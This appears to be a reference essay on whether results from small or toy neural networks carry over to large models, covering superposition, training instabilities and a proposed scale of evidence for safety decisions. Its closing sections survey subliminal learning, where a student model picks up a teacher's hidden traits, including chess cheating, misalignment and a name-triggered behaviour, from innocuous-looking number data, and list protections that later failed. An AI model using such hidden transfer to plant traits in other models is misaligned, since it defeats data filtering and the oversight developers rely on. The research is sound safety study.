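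The continuity that Olsson's team saw was therefore compatible with a change of mechanism. Part of the disagreement comes from how in-context learning was measured. Predicting late tokens in ordinary text is a different ability from learning a task from examples, and copying names and phrases may matter much more for predicting late tokens. Induction heads carried over to large models, but the claim that they account for most in-context learning did not hold for learning from examples. Researchers discovered this only by intervening in larger models.

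### Failures at a high learning rate

Teams that train large transformers have reported runs in which the loss suddenly rises and may never come back down, with settings that caused no trouble in smaller models. Studying these failures at full size is expensive. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two of these failures in small models by raising the learning rate.

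One of the failures starts in the attention heads. A head scores each earlier token and uses the softmax to turn the scores into shares of its attention. If there are only two tokens and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one gets 88%. If training makes the scores ten times larger, the difference becomes 20 and the lower-scoring token gets about two billionths. The head then draws on a single token, and the gradient that could correct it almost vanishes. Engineers had prevented this failure in large models by normalizing the vectors the head uses to compute its scores. Wortsman's team found that the same remedy worked in small models at high learning rates. The other failure affects the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and the remedy used for it in large models also worked in small ones.

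A small model can fail at a high learning rate for many reasons, so the failure alone would have been weak evidence that small and large models fail from the same cause. The fact that the same remedy works for both is much stronger evidence, because a treatment for oversized attention scores should not help a model that is failing for some other reason.

The team also found that, at a given learning rate, the largest attention score grew with model size in a regular way. They extended this trend to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01 without normalized vectors. When they trained the model, it became unstable as predicted.

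They also found that gradients shrink as models grow. AdamW divides a running average of each gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If the typical gradient is 10⁻⁶, the constant reduces the step by about 1%. If it is 10⁻⁸, the constant halves the step. A constant that is harmless in a small model can therefore slow the training of a large one, and researchers can predict this by plotting gradient size against model size.

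In both cases the team knew what to look for because larger runs had already failed and engineers had traced the cause to attention scores. Without that history, a researcher would have had hundreds of quantities to extrapolate and little reason to pick attention scores.

### A schedule for weight decay

Developers routinely choose training settings on a small model and then use them on a large one. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works for weight decay. They trained language models of four sizes with Muon, an optimizer that takes steps of roughly the same size however large the gradient is. Some models had constant weight decay, and others had strong decay for the first 10% of training and none afterwards. The table shows how much each option lowered the final loss, in nats per token, compared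 with no decay. A gain of 0.01 means the model gives the correct next token about 1% more probability on average.

| Parameters | Best constant strength tried | Gain from constant decay | Gain from early decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 million | 0.05 | 0.0092 | 0.0150 |
| 405 million | 0.02 | 0.0075 | 0.0250 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.003 | 0.0011 | 0.0248 |
| 3.4 billion | 0.001 | −0.0011 | 0.0112 |

At the two smaller sizes, every constant strength of decay the team tried was better than no decay. At 1.4 billion parameters, only the two weakest strengths were better, and only slightly. Early decay helped at every size.

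The team also searched for the best schedule at 162 million parameters. They found that a decay strength of 0.15 for the first 44% of training worked best, and used it unchanged at 1.4 billion. The larger model finished 0.0275 nats ahead of the one without decay. The best of several schedules that the team tried at the larger size was only 0.002 nats better than the reused one. Anyone who had compared the models when the decay ended would have rejected the schedule, because the model with decay was then 0.26 nats behind. It caught up only after 73% of training.

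This result comes from a single run at 1.4 billion parameters, but it is unlikely to be luck. In five repetitions at 162 million parameters, the final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.003 nats, a tenth of the gain.

Because the 3.4-billion-parameter model trains for longer than the 1.4-billion-parameter one, the same decay schedule can mean either the same percentage of training or the same number of steps. Arefin and colleagues found a gain of only 0.005 nats when they kept the percentage, applying decay for the first 44% of training, and 0.0194 nats when they kept the number of steps. A developer could not have told from the results at 162 million parameters which of the two to hold fixed.

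The researchers partly understand why early decay has a late effect. It leaves the weights smaller long after it stops, and because Muon's steps have a nearly fixed size, each step then changes the weights by a larger proportion. To test this at 162 million parameters, they held the size of the weights constant and imposed the proportional step sizes they had recorded in a run with early decay. This reproduced the gain. They could not repeat the test at 1.4 billion parameters. They also don't know why larger proportional steps help in this case, since decay that starts 60% of the way through training also shrinks the weights but makes the final loss worse. With AdamW in place of Muon, early decay helped at 162 million parameters but not at 405 million.

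### A toy model of superposition

Neurons in language models often respond to several things that seem unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small network to investigate one possible cause. Its input x is a list of n features, which stand for concepts such as a floppy ear in an image or the name of a famous person in a text. The network has to squeeze them into a shorter list h of m numbers and then recover them:

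h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in h that represents one feature, Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of adjustable numbers. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on important features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

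The role of sparsity is easiest to see when a network has only one number in which to store two equally important features. The network can store one feature and always guess the other's average. The expected loss is then p/3 − p²/4, where p = 1 − S is the probability that a feature is active. It can also store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. When only x₁ is active, h is positive, and the ReLU recovers x₁ and sets the estimate of x₂ to zero. Errors occur only when both features are active, and the expected loss is p²/3.

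| Probability that a feature is active | Loss if the network stores one feature | Loss if it stores both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing both is better whenever p is below 4/7. This is superposition, representing more features than dimensions and tolerating some interference between them. Like compression in the tanh network, it depends on the activation function. Without the ReLU, an active x₁ would also produce a spurious negative value for x₂, and storing both would be at least twice as bad as storing one at every level of sparsity.

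With five features and two dimensions, the trained network stored only the two most important features when all were always active. It stored four in opposite pairs when each feature was inactive 80% of the time, and all five in a pentagon at 90%. In other versions, the features formed triangles and tetrahedrons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was at least partly peculiar to the toy model, and wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They considered the main result a demonstration that superposition can occur in a fairly natural setting. In the terms used for Schelling's grid, this is a how-possibly explanation of polysemantic neurons.

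The field nevertheless built a research programme on it. If superposition makes single neurons respond to several unrelated features, researchers need another unit to study, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gave these polysemantic neurons as the reason for looking for one. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. The toy model is also used to test such tools, because its true features are known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), for example, checks whether a method for splitting a network into parts can recover the columns of W. A method that fails this test is probably faulty, even if language models turn out to differ from the toy model.

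Others have extended the toy model to safety problems. Elhage's team found that its vulnerability to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors) more than tripled as superposition formed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) varied sparsity in a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and reports that superposition controls vulnerability in that model and that vulnerability also controls superposition. It notes that nobody can measure superposition exactly in a real model, because that would require a list of the features the model has learned.

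### The dispute over real neurons

The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is one explanation of the polysemanticity researchers observe. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles and there are as many dimensions as features, so nothing is in superposition.

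*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the evidence that convinced much of the field. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the best-known example, a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. On re-examination, no later part of the network uses that combination to recover the car feature. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had made sense either, which Cammarata attributed to an architecture that made it hard for deep layers to learn. With an improved architecture, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

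The size of the network and its training data stayed the same, so if the neurons had mixed concepts because there were too many features for too few neurons, the mixing should have persisted. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, neurons came to represent broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated ones. The toy model could hardly have produced this result, because the features in its main experiments are independent of one another and so do not form broader categories. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a network with too few dimensions as either dropping some of the features or representing them all with overlap.

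For language models the evidence is less direct. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents these figures as preliminary and says they depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what one regards as a single job, which is hard to judge. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". This could be considered one job because each response developed from the last, or two because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy".

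*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, describes neurons by what they add to the model's output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds to two otherwise unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. When outputs were considered too, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Some of the polysemanticity that superposition was meant to explain may therefore have come from describing neurons only by their inputs.

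*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that describing how a model carries out a task requires no more neurons than autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialized blocks of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

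A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), soon showed how much the last result depends on what one counts. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, nobody can follow 286,000 of them for a single token. The study doesn't test Cammarata's main claim, that each neuron has a single function.

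Older networks also provide some evidence on the other side. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, combinations of neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons. This result may also be due to the old architecture, but nobody seems to have tested that.

The toy model may still be right about another part of the transformer, the residual stream, which is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The toy model's list h has no activation function, so one can rotate it without changing what the network computes, and no individual entry is special. Elhage and colleagues said in 2022 that h resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects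 something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. If that is correct, the recent findings about neurons are evidence against an extension of the toy model and don't test its original form.

The original form also relies on a vulnerable assumption, that features are directions that simply add together. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these directions to have these effects, so they show that a model can respond to directions in this way, but not that its own features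 usually behave like this.

Safety work needs the chosen units to be useful, and researchers can test this by intervening on them without settling the theory. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons steered the behaviour of open models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

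### Comparing the four cases

| Finding | Prediction in numbers | Variable that links small and large | Sizes in between | Intervention in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads explain in-context learning | None | Number of layers, but only for whether the heads can form | Many, up to 13 billion parameters | Removing heads pointed to a different mechanism |
| Oversized attention scores make training fail | Yes, and a 4.8-billion-parameter run confirmed it | Learning rate and model size | Yes | The same remedy works |
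| Early weight decay lowers the final loss | The schedule, but not the size of the gain | Unclear, either the share of training or the number of steps | Yes | The schedule helped at 1.4 billion and, less, at 3.4 billion |
| Superposition explains polysemantic neurons | None for real networks | Sparsity of features, which nobody can measure in a real model | Image networks over a 300-fold range, with contrary results | Tests of neurons, but none of superposition itself |

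Testing models of intermediate size is useful, but it was not enough in the case of induction heads. Olsson's team tested more model sizes than anyone else and saw the same pattern in all of them, yet the explanation changed when other researchers removed heads from larger models. Observing the same pattern across sizes shows that an effect persists, but researchers need to intervene on the models to show that it still has the same cause.

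A trend that is about to fail is easier to spot when researchers predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. In the weight decay study, constant decay gave gains of 0.0092 and 0.0075 nats at the two smallest sizes. If the gain had kept falling by the same amount with each doubling in size, it would have been about 0.005 at 1.4 billion parameters, but it was 0.001. The same extrapolation for early decay gives a gain of 0.039, but the actual gain was 0.025, although the team used a slightly weaker decay at that size. Early decay counts as a success only because the claim was that it would help, and a developer who needed to know by how much would have overestimated both gains.

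Wortsman's case is the most convincing of the four because of its control parameter, the learning rate. Raising the learning rate in a small model causes the same failure as increasing the model's size, so researchers can study the failure with little compute and check in advance how close a large run is to it. Superposition also has a control parameter, sparsity, but only inside the toy model. Sparsity determines the toy model's behavior, but nobody can list a language model's features, so nobody can tell whether a language model is above or below the threshold. The toy model therefore makes no falsifiable prediction about any given language model, which helps explain why the field relied on it for four years before anyone seriously challenged the examples behind it.

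Researchers thought these four findings were worth following up, so the four cases can't show how often small-scale findings carry over in general. Researchers rarely pay for a large training run to confirm that an unpromising result doesn't carry over.

### Solvable settings as a route to theory

Ideally, we would have a theory to establish that a control parameter will work at new sizes. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging, and that simple solvable settings are helping to develop it. They compare deep linear networks to the hydrogen atom, which physicists could solve exactly and then use to build intuition about atoms they could not solve. Their case also rests on limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws such as the one relating loss to model size, theories of training settings, and regularities that recur across very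 different networks.

Simon's team sees complexity as the main obstacle to a theory of training, since nothing about training is hidden from the experimenter. Some may object that the complexity is hopeless, but the team argues that a theory need not describe every weight, just as fluid mechanics does not follow every molecule. Another objection is that engineers have managed well without theory. The team accepts that theory still plays little role in daily practice, but notes that people built aeroplanes before there was a good theory of flight, and that the theory then led to better aeroplanes.

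Their best evidence on this last point is the transfer of settings from small models to large ones. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however small the gradient. A neuron with n inputs adds up n of these changes, which tend to push its total in the same direction, so one step changes the total by about ηn. Doubling the network's width therefore doubles the effect of a given learning rate, and the developer has to halve the rate to compensate. A method called μP applies this reasoning to every layer, so that a learning rate chosen on a narrow network remains close to the best one for a wide network. Arefin's team had no similar calculation to determine what to hold fixed when they had to choose between a percentage of training and a number of steps.

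The answer about complexity is less satisfactory for safety. Simon and colleagues hope the theory will provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work", and they argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. But they say the work so far favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees, and mostly describes coarse aggregate statistics. Such a theory could predict a model's loss very accurately without predicting whether the model will behave badly in a rare situation.

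They also expect the theory to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and consider this acceptable in exchange for a simple account of realistic networks. If so, a counterexample in a tiny network would not refute a claim about large ones, nor would a success there give it much support. The small models in the studies of instability and weight decay avoid this problem because they are ordinary language models with fewer parameters, trained on the same kind of text by the same methods. A transformer that learns addition modulo 113, by contrast, is the kind of special case where the theory's supporters accept that it may fail.

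## Evidential standards matched to the use made of a result

The standard of evidence for a toy result should depend on how the result will be used. The same result can be strong enough to justify running another experiment but too weak to justify releasing a language model, because a mistaken release does much more harm than a wasted experiment.

### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgments because no evidence makes a hypothesis certain. They have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

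Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices scientists make before reaching a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of liver tissue. Counting borderline slides as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm, while counting them as healthy raises the risk of missing a real danger. Researchers who study toy networks make similar choices, such as Ootani's 70% cutoff for grokking. A different cutoff could have changed the share of runs counted as successful.

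Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists can avoid these judgments by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others. Rudner had already argued that anyone who reports a probability has accepted that the evidence supports that number. Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful for toy models, because researchers who train tiny networks rarely know what would be lost by delaying a release.

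### A threshold for delay

Suppose a developer can delay a release to run more checks. The delay costs 1 unit, and releasing a model with an undetected dangerous failure costs 50. If the probability of such a failure is p, releasing immediately has an expected cost of 50p, so the developer should delay when

50p > 1, which means p > 0.02

This assumes the checks would always find the failure. If they found it only half the time, the threshold would rise to 4%. The costs are also very uncertain in practice. If an undetected failure costs 5 units, the threshold is 20%, and if it costs 5,000, the threshold is 0.02%.

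Doubt about transfer limits how far a toy result can change p, the probability of failure. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a toy network resembles the target in the relevant way, and that the toy test is always right if it does and no better than a coin toss if it doesn't. A reassuring result then has a probability of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 if the target is safe and 0.3 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.3. This lowers a developer's starting probability of failure from 10% to only 4.5%, so the developer should still delay. An alarming result of the same strength raises a starting probability of 1% to 2.3%, which is just enough to justify a delay.

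### Standards from other fields

Companies can use computer simulations to support an application to sell a medical device in the United States. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a "risk-informed framework" for deciding how much evidence a simulation needs. Pathmanathan (2024) explained in an FDA webinar of the same title that a company starts with a specific question about the real world, such as whether a device will resist fracture under the worst expected load, because "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The company then describes what the simulation will contribute and what other evidence it will use, and assesses the risk that a wrong result would lead to harm. It plans evidence for the simulation to match that risk, justifies the plan before collecting the evidence, and then judges whether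 the evidence was good enough.

The risk has two components, model influence and decision consequence. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility*, a summary of a later FDA draft on AI models, defines the first as how much the model's evidence contributes relative to other evidence, and the second as how serious the harm from a wrong decision could be. In CMAC's *Stage 3*, a guide from a British centre for research on making medicines, the two together determine how much checking a model needs. A toy result has little influence if it is one of ten separate reasons to trust an AI system, and a lot if it is the only one.

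The FDA's approach also grades each kind of evidence. In Pathmanathan's example, a company might test one sample, several, or enough to be statistically relevant, depending on the risk. The number of random seeds in a toy-model study could be graded similarly. But the 2023 guidance covers simulations based on physical principles and excludes standalone machine learning models. It also relies heavily on comparing simulations with physical tests, which is impossible for future AI systems.

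Sensitivity auditing examines the whole process behind a model that informs policy, including how the analysts framed the question and which assumptions they left unstated. The European Commission's guidelines on impact assessment recommend it when people disagree about the nature of the problem. Auditors check whether analysts understated their uncertainty to make a result look firm, or exaggerated it to avoid regulation. People on either side of a dispute about AI risk could misstate uncertainty in both of these ways.

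In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every plausible combination of choices and report all the results. One study concluded that hurricanes with female names are deadlier than those with male names. When other researchers ran thousands of plausible variations of the statistical model on the same data, the original estimate was an extreme outlier. For a toy network, three activation functions, three initialization scales and three strengths of weight decay make 27 combinations. With five seeds each, this requires 135 training runs, which is feasible when the network is tiny. Looking at where the effect fails, as in the worst-case tests of sharpness measures, is more useful than calculating the share of combinations that show it. That share is not the probability that the effect is real, because researchers choose which combinations to include.

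Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. Some defeaters are evidence that the step's conclusion is false, while others show only that the evidence does not support it. For example, a developer might argue that a model will generalize well because its training ended at a flat minimum. Dinh and colleagues' rescaled networks compute the same function as the originals with very different sharpness, so they undermine this inference without showing that the model will generalize badly.

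AI safety has had at least one early attempt to grade findings this way. An evidence set compiled under Evan Hubinger's mentorship listed published findings about inductive bias, with ratings of whether each effect was real and whether it persisted or grew with scale. The compiler rated grokking "unknown" on both counts but important if true. The ratings were one person's judgments. Because it seemed intuitive, the compiler at first included the claim that a single training step does not change a network's behaviour dramatically. A commenter pointed out that if a network rates two actions at 0.4999999 and 0.5000001 and takes the higher one, a tiny change can reverse its choice. The compiler then moved the claim to a list of mistakes.

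Olsson's team graded its evidence more carefully, rating it separately for small and large models. But neither scheme specifies how a finding at each grade may be used.

### A proposed scale

The standards in this table are this reference's own proposal, and no regulator or research community has adopted them.

| Use of the result | Minimum evidence | What this does not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a hypothesis | The effect appears with several seeds in one toy setting, and the researchers also report the settings in which it failed | A claim about any large model |
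| Raise a doubt about a safety claim | The effect also survives a test that could have ruled it out as an artefact. Either the safety argument has a premise general enough to cover the toy network, or the target could plausibly meet the conditions of the toy network's mechanism | A claim that the system is dangerous |
| Forecast a behaviour | Researchers have measured the mechanism's conditions in the target, or in smaller models trained in the same way. Intervening in those models has the expected effect, and a numerical prediction made in advance has come true at a larger size | A forecast far outside the tested range |
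| Support a claim that a system is safe | Tests of the system itself under its intended conditions of use, including determined attempts to make it fail, and an answer to every known defeater. Toy results can help explain why the tests would detect a failure | Use under other conditions |

These are minimums, and the evidence should be stronger when a mistake would have worse consequences. The minimum is enough to support a doubt that a developer could settle with an afternoon's test, but a doubt that would stop a release for a year needs stronger support. The required tests should also differ in ways that rule out rival explanations.

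Wortsman and colleagues' work on oversized attention scores meets the standard for a forecast, because a larger training run confirmed their prediction. The hidden circuit Nanda found is enough to suggest a hypothesis about language models, and it can cast doubt on the general claim that nothing changes inside a network while its test score stays flat.

### Why a toy example can raise a doubt but not remove one

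A claim that a system is safe normally covers a great many situations, so one successful test leaves nearly all of them untested, even though one failure is enough to refute the claim that a model never fails. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than 2% of situations, a developer needs 149 tests without a failure, each drawn at random from those situations. Tests of a toy network do not count towards the 149 because they do not test the model itself.

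A result from a toy network can still cast doubt on a safety argument, because such arguments often contain premises general enough to cover toy networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* refutes the premise that networks that give the same answers use the same algorithm, even though the networks it studies are tiny. A developer could restrict the premise to large language models, but would then need evidence from those models to support it.

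A toy result can remove a doubt that came entirely from another toy result. If someone worried about large models only because a tanh network appeared to compress its inputs, showing that the apparent compression came from the binning used to measure it removes their reason for worry.

Reassuring toy evidence can lower the probability of failure slightly, which is sometimes enough. With the ratio of 2.3, it would lower a developer's estimate from 4% to about 1.8%, below the 2% threshold. But this calculation depends on the 40% chance that the toy network resembles the target, which is an invented number. If the chance were 10%, the same result would leave the probability at about 3.3%. Estimating this chance requires measurements in larger models, which would then provide much of the reassurance.

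### Whether the scale favours alarm

These rules apply to arguments for danger as well as arguments for safety, which is a reply to the possible objection that they let anyone block a release with a contrived example. For example, the toy addition network that Belrose and Pope cite weakened one version of the counting argument for schemers. A claim that a particular system *will* cause harm is a forecast, so it has to meet the higher standard for forecasts.

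The scale requires stronger evidence from a developer who says a system is safe than from a critic who doubts it. This is reasonable when an undetected failure would do much more harm than a delay, as in the threshold calculation. If a model would prevent many deaths, delaying it might do 10 units of harm instead of 1, which would raise the threshold from 2% to 20%. Critics should also have to name the premise they doubt, so that the developer can test it, rather than rely on a general feeling that small networks behave strangely.

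### Whether strict standards arrive too late

Another objection is that good evidence takes too long to collect, since developers can train and release new models while researchers are still arguing over a small experiment. This would be a serious problem if every precaution required a confirmed forecast, but the scale requires much less evidence for easy precautions. Raising a doubt takes only a few small experiments, and the developer can often respond by testing the actual system without settling the theory.

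The objection is stronger once a system is in use, because waiting for more evidence leaves people exposed to the possible failure. Before release, waiting only postpones the benefits. Developers can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which results would make them restrict or withdraw a model, much as the FDA's framework asks companies to justify their plans before they collect evidence. This does not help with failures that nobody thought to test for.

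### Subliminal learning and its theorem

Subliminal learning is a good test of the scale because the evidence includes a theorem, a toy demonstration and experiments on language models. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only numbers in the requested format and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on them. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers could become misaligned in the same way.

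Their theorem concerns a teacher and student that start with the same weights. Let Δ be a small change that training makes to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of how much each output that the student imitates depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. With squared error, one step of imitation at learning rate η changes the student's weights by

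s = η Jᵀ J Δ

The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · s = η |JΔ|²

A squared length is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. If the teacher's change was a gradient step that reduced some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose one output is h = w₁ + w₂, and the teacher's training raised only w₁, by 0.1. The teacher's h is then 0.1 higher than the student's. At a learning rate of 0.1, imitation raises both of the student's weights by 0.01, so w₁ moves in the teacher's direction even though a change in either weight could have raised the teacher's h. In a student with different starting weights, h might fall when w₁ rises, and the same imitation would then lower w₁.

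The theorem covers a single small step, and the overlap it guarantees can be zero. It shows that shared starting weights are sufficient for the student to move towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, but not that they are necessary.

### The digit demonstration

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the ten outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It never trains on images of digits, but it classifies them much better than chance.

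Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this with 100 seeds and three auxiliary outputs. The students averaged 55% accuracy, ranging from 26% to 76%, where chance is about 10%. To test whether the theorem's mechanism continues beyond the first step, they compared the gradient for imitating the teacher with the gradient for classifying digits. The two pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When they removed the shared part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the auxiliary outputs just as well. This is good causal evidence about the small network.

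Liminal training is a countermeasure that keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training, then gradually relaxes this constraint. Other researchers had found that it worked in small language models, but in the digit network it lowered average accuracy only to 49%. This raises doubt about relying on the countermeasure, but does not show that it fails in language models.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extended the mathematics and showed that the digit network's transfer passes through the hidden layers that both sets of outputs share. It calls shared starting weights "a strict prerequisite", and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that transfer between language models requires them. Neither conclusion follows from the original theorem.

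Evidence also suggests that the digit network is a poor stand-in for a language model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" has roughly the same effect on a language model as adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. Training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. Adding that vector to the original model made it favour cats, and removing the vector's contribution from the student eliminated more than half of the effect. But when they limited the digit network to learning fixed shifts of this kind, its accuracy stayed close to chance. The two systems may therefore show the same effect for different reasons.

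### Disputed conditions in language models

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension, the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

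Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the instructions that came before the question. At rank 32, a student trained with a Qwen model's default instructions named the wolf 50% of the time with those instructions but 13% without them. They concluded that the effect was fragile.

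*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) overturned the conclusion about LoRA five months later. Nief's team had used one learning rate at every rank, but low ranks need higher learning rates. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately at each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With about 26,000 examples, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. With 500,000 examples, transfer was strong in both cases. They chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer, which is appropriate for testing whether transfer can happen but may overstate how much happens in ordinary training. In the digit network, transfer instead peaked at ranks between 8 and 64.

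The strict form of the claim about starting weights also failed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested pairs of small Pythia models. When the teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control student, and among these the median increase was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and training data order, the share was 19% and the median increase was 0.8 points, although the largest was 61. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

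Tang and colleagues found that a set of publicly released models, supposedly trained from different starting weights, had in fact started from the same ones, so they had to train new models. Without this check, they might have mistaken transfer between models with the same starting weights for transfer between models with different ones.

They also trained students directly on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, and preferences again passed between different models. But these probabilities cover animal names too. When they excluded the names from a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one. Some of the transfer between different models may therefore be ordinary learning from a visible signal.

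### Applying the scale to subliminal learning

The first experiments were enough to suggest that hidden traits can pass between models, and to raise doubt about whether removing every reference to a harmful trait makes training data safe. The digit-network result alone could have refuted the premise that a network learns only what its training data appears to be about. The language-model experiments made the doubt about filtering much stronger because they used the same kind of system and training method that developers use.

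More recent work tests traits closer to those that worry safety researchers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess. The student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Another student partly learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, although its training data contained no names or French. Dubiński and colleagues call their results "an existence proof", which is enough to raise a doubt.

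The evidence does not yet meet the standard for forecasting how much of a trait will pass to a given student. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from instructed teachers in only one of four models. Blank and colleagues had some success at prediction. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire the preferences that the researchers could produce by adding a vector to the original model (rank correlation 0.75). But Tang and colleagues found that a similar relationship in Pythia was no longer detectable once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's own preference. Dubiński's student models also learned skills that a single added vector reproduced only partly.

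Failed attempts to produce the effect could have reassured a developer in several ways, but other researchers soon found exceptions.

| Supposed protection | Evidence for it | Later exception |
|---|---|---|
| Training all the weights | Nief and Blank found no transfer | Feng found strong transfer with 500,000 examples |
| Using plain gradient descent instead of an optimizer like Adam | Blank found no transfer | Feng and Tang found transfer at higher learning rates, in Feng's case only with enough distinct examples |
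| Using a student with different starting weights | Cloud and Blank found no transfer between different models | Tang found transfer, though usually much weaker |

The original negative results may all be correct for the settings the researchers tested, but it would be a mistake to assume they hold in other settings. Using a student with different starting weights still seems a sensible precaution, since it usually weakens the effect, but it is not enough to support a claim that the student is safe.

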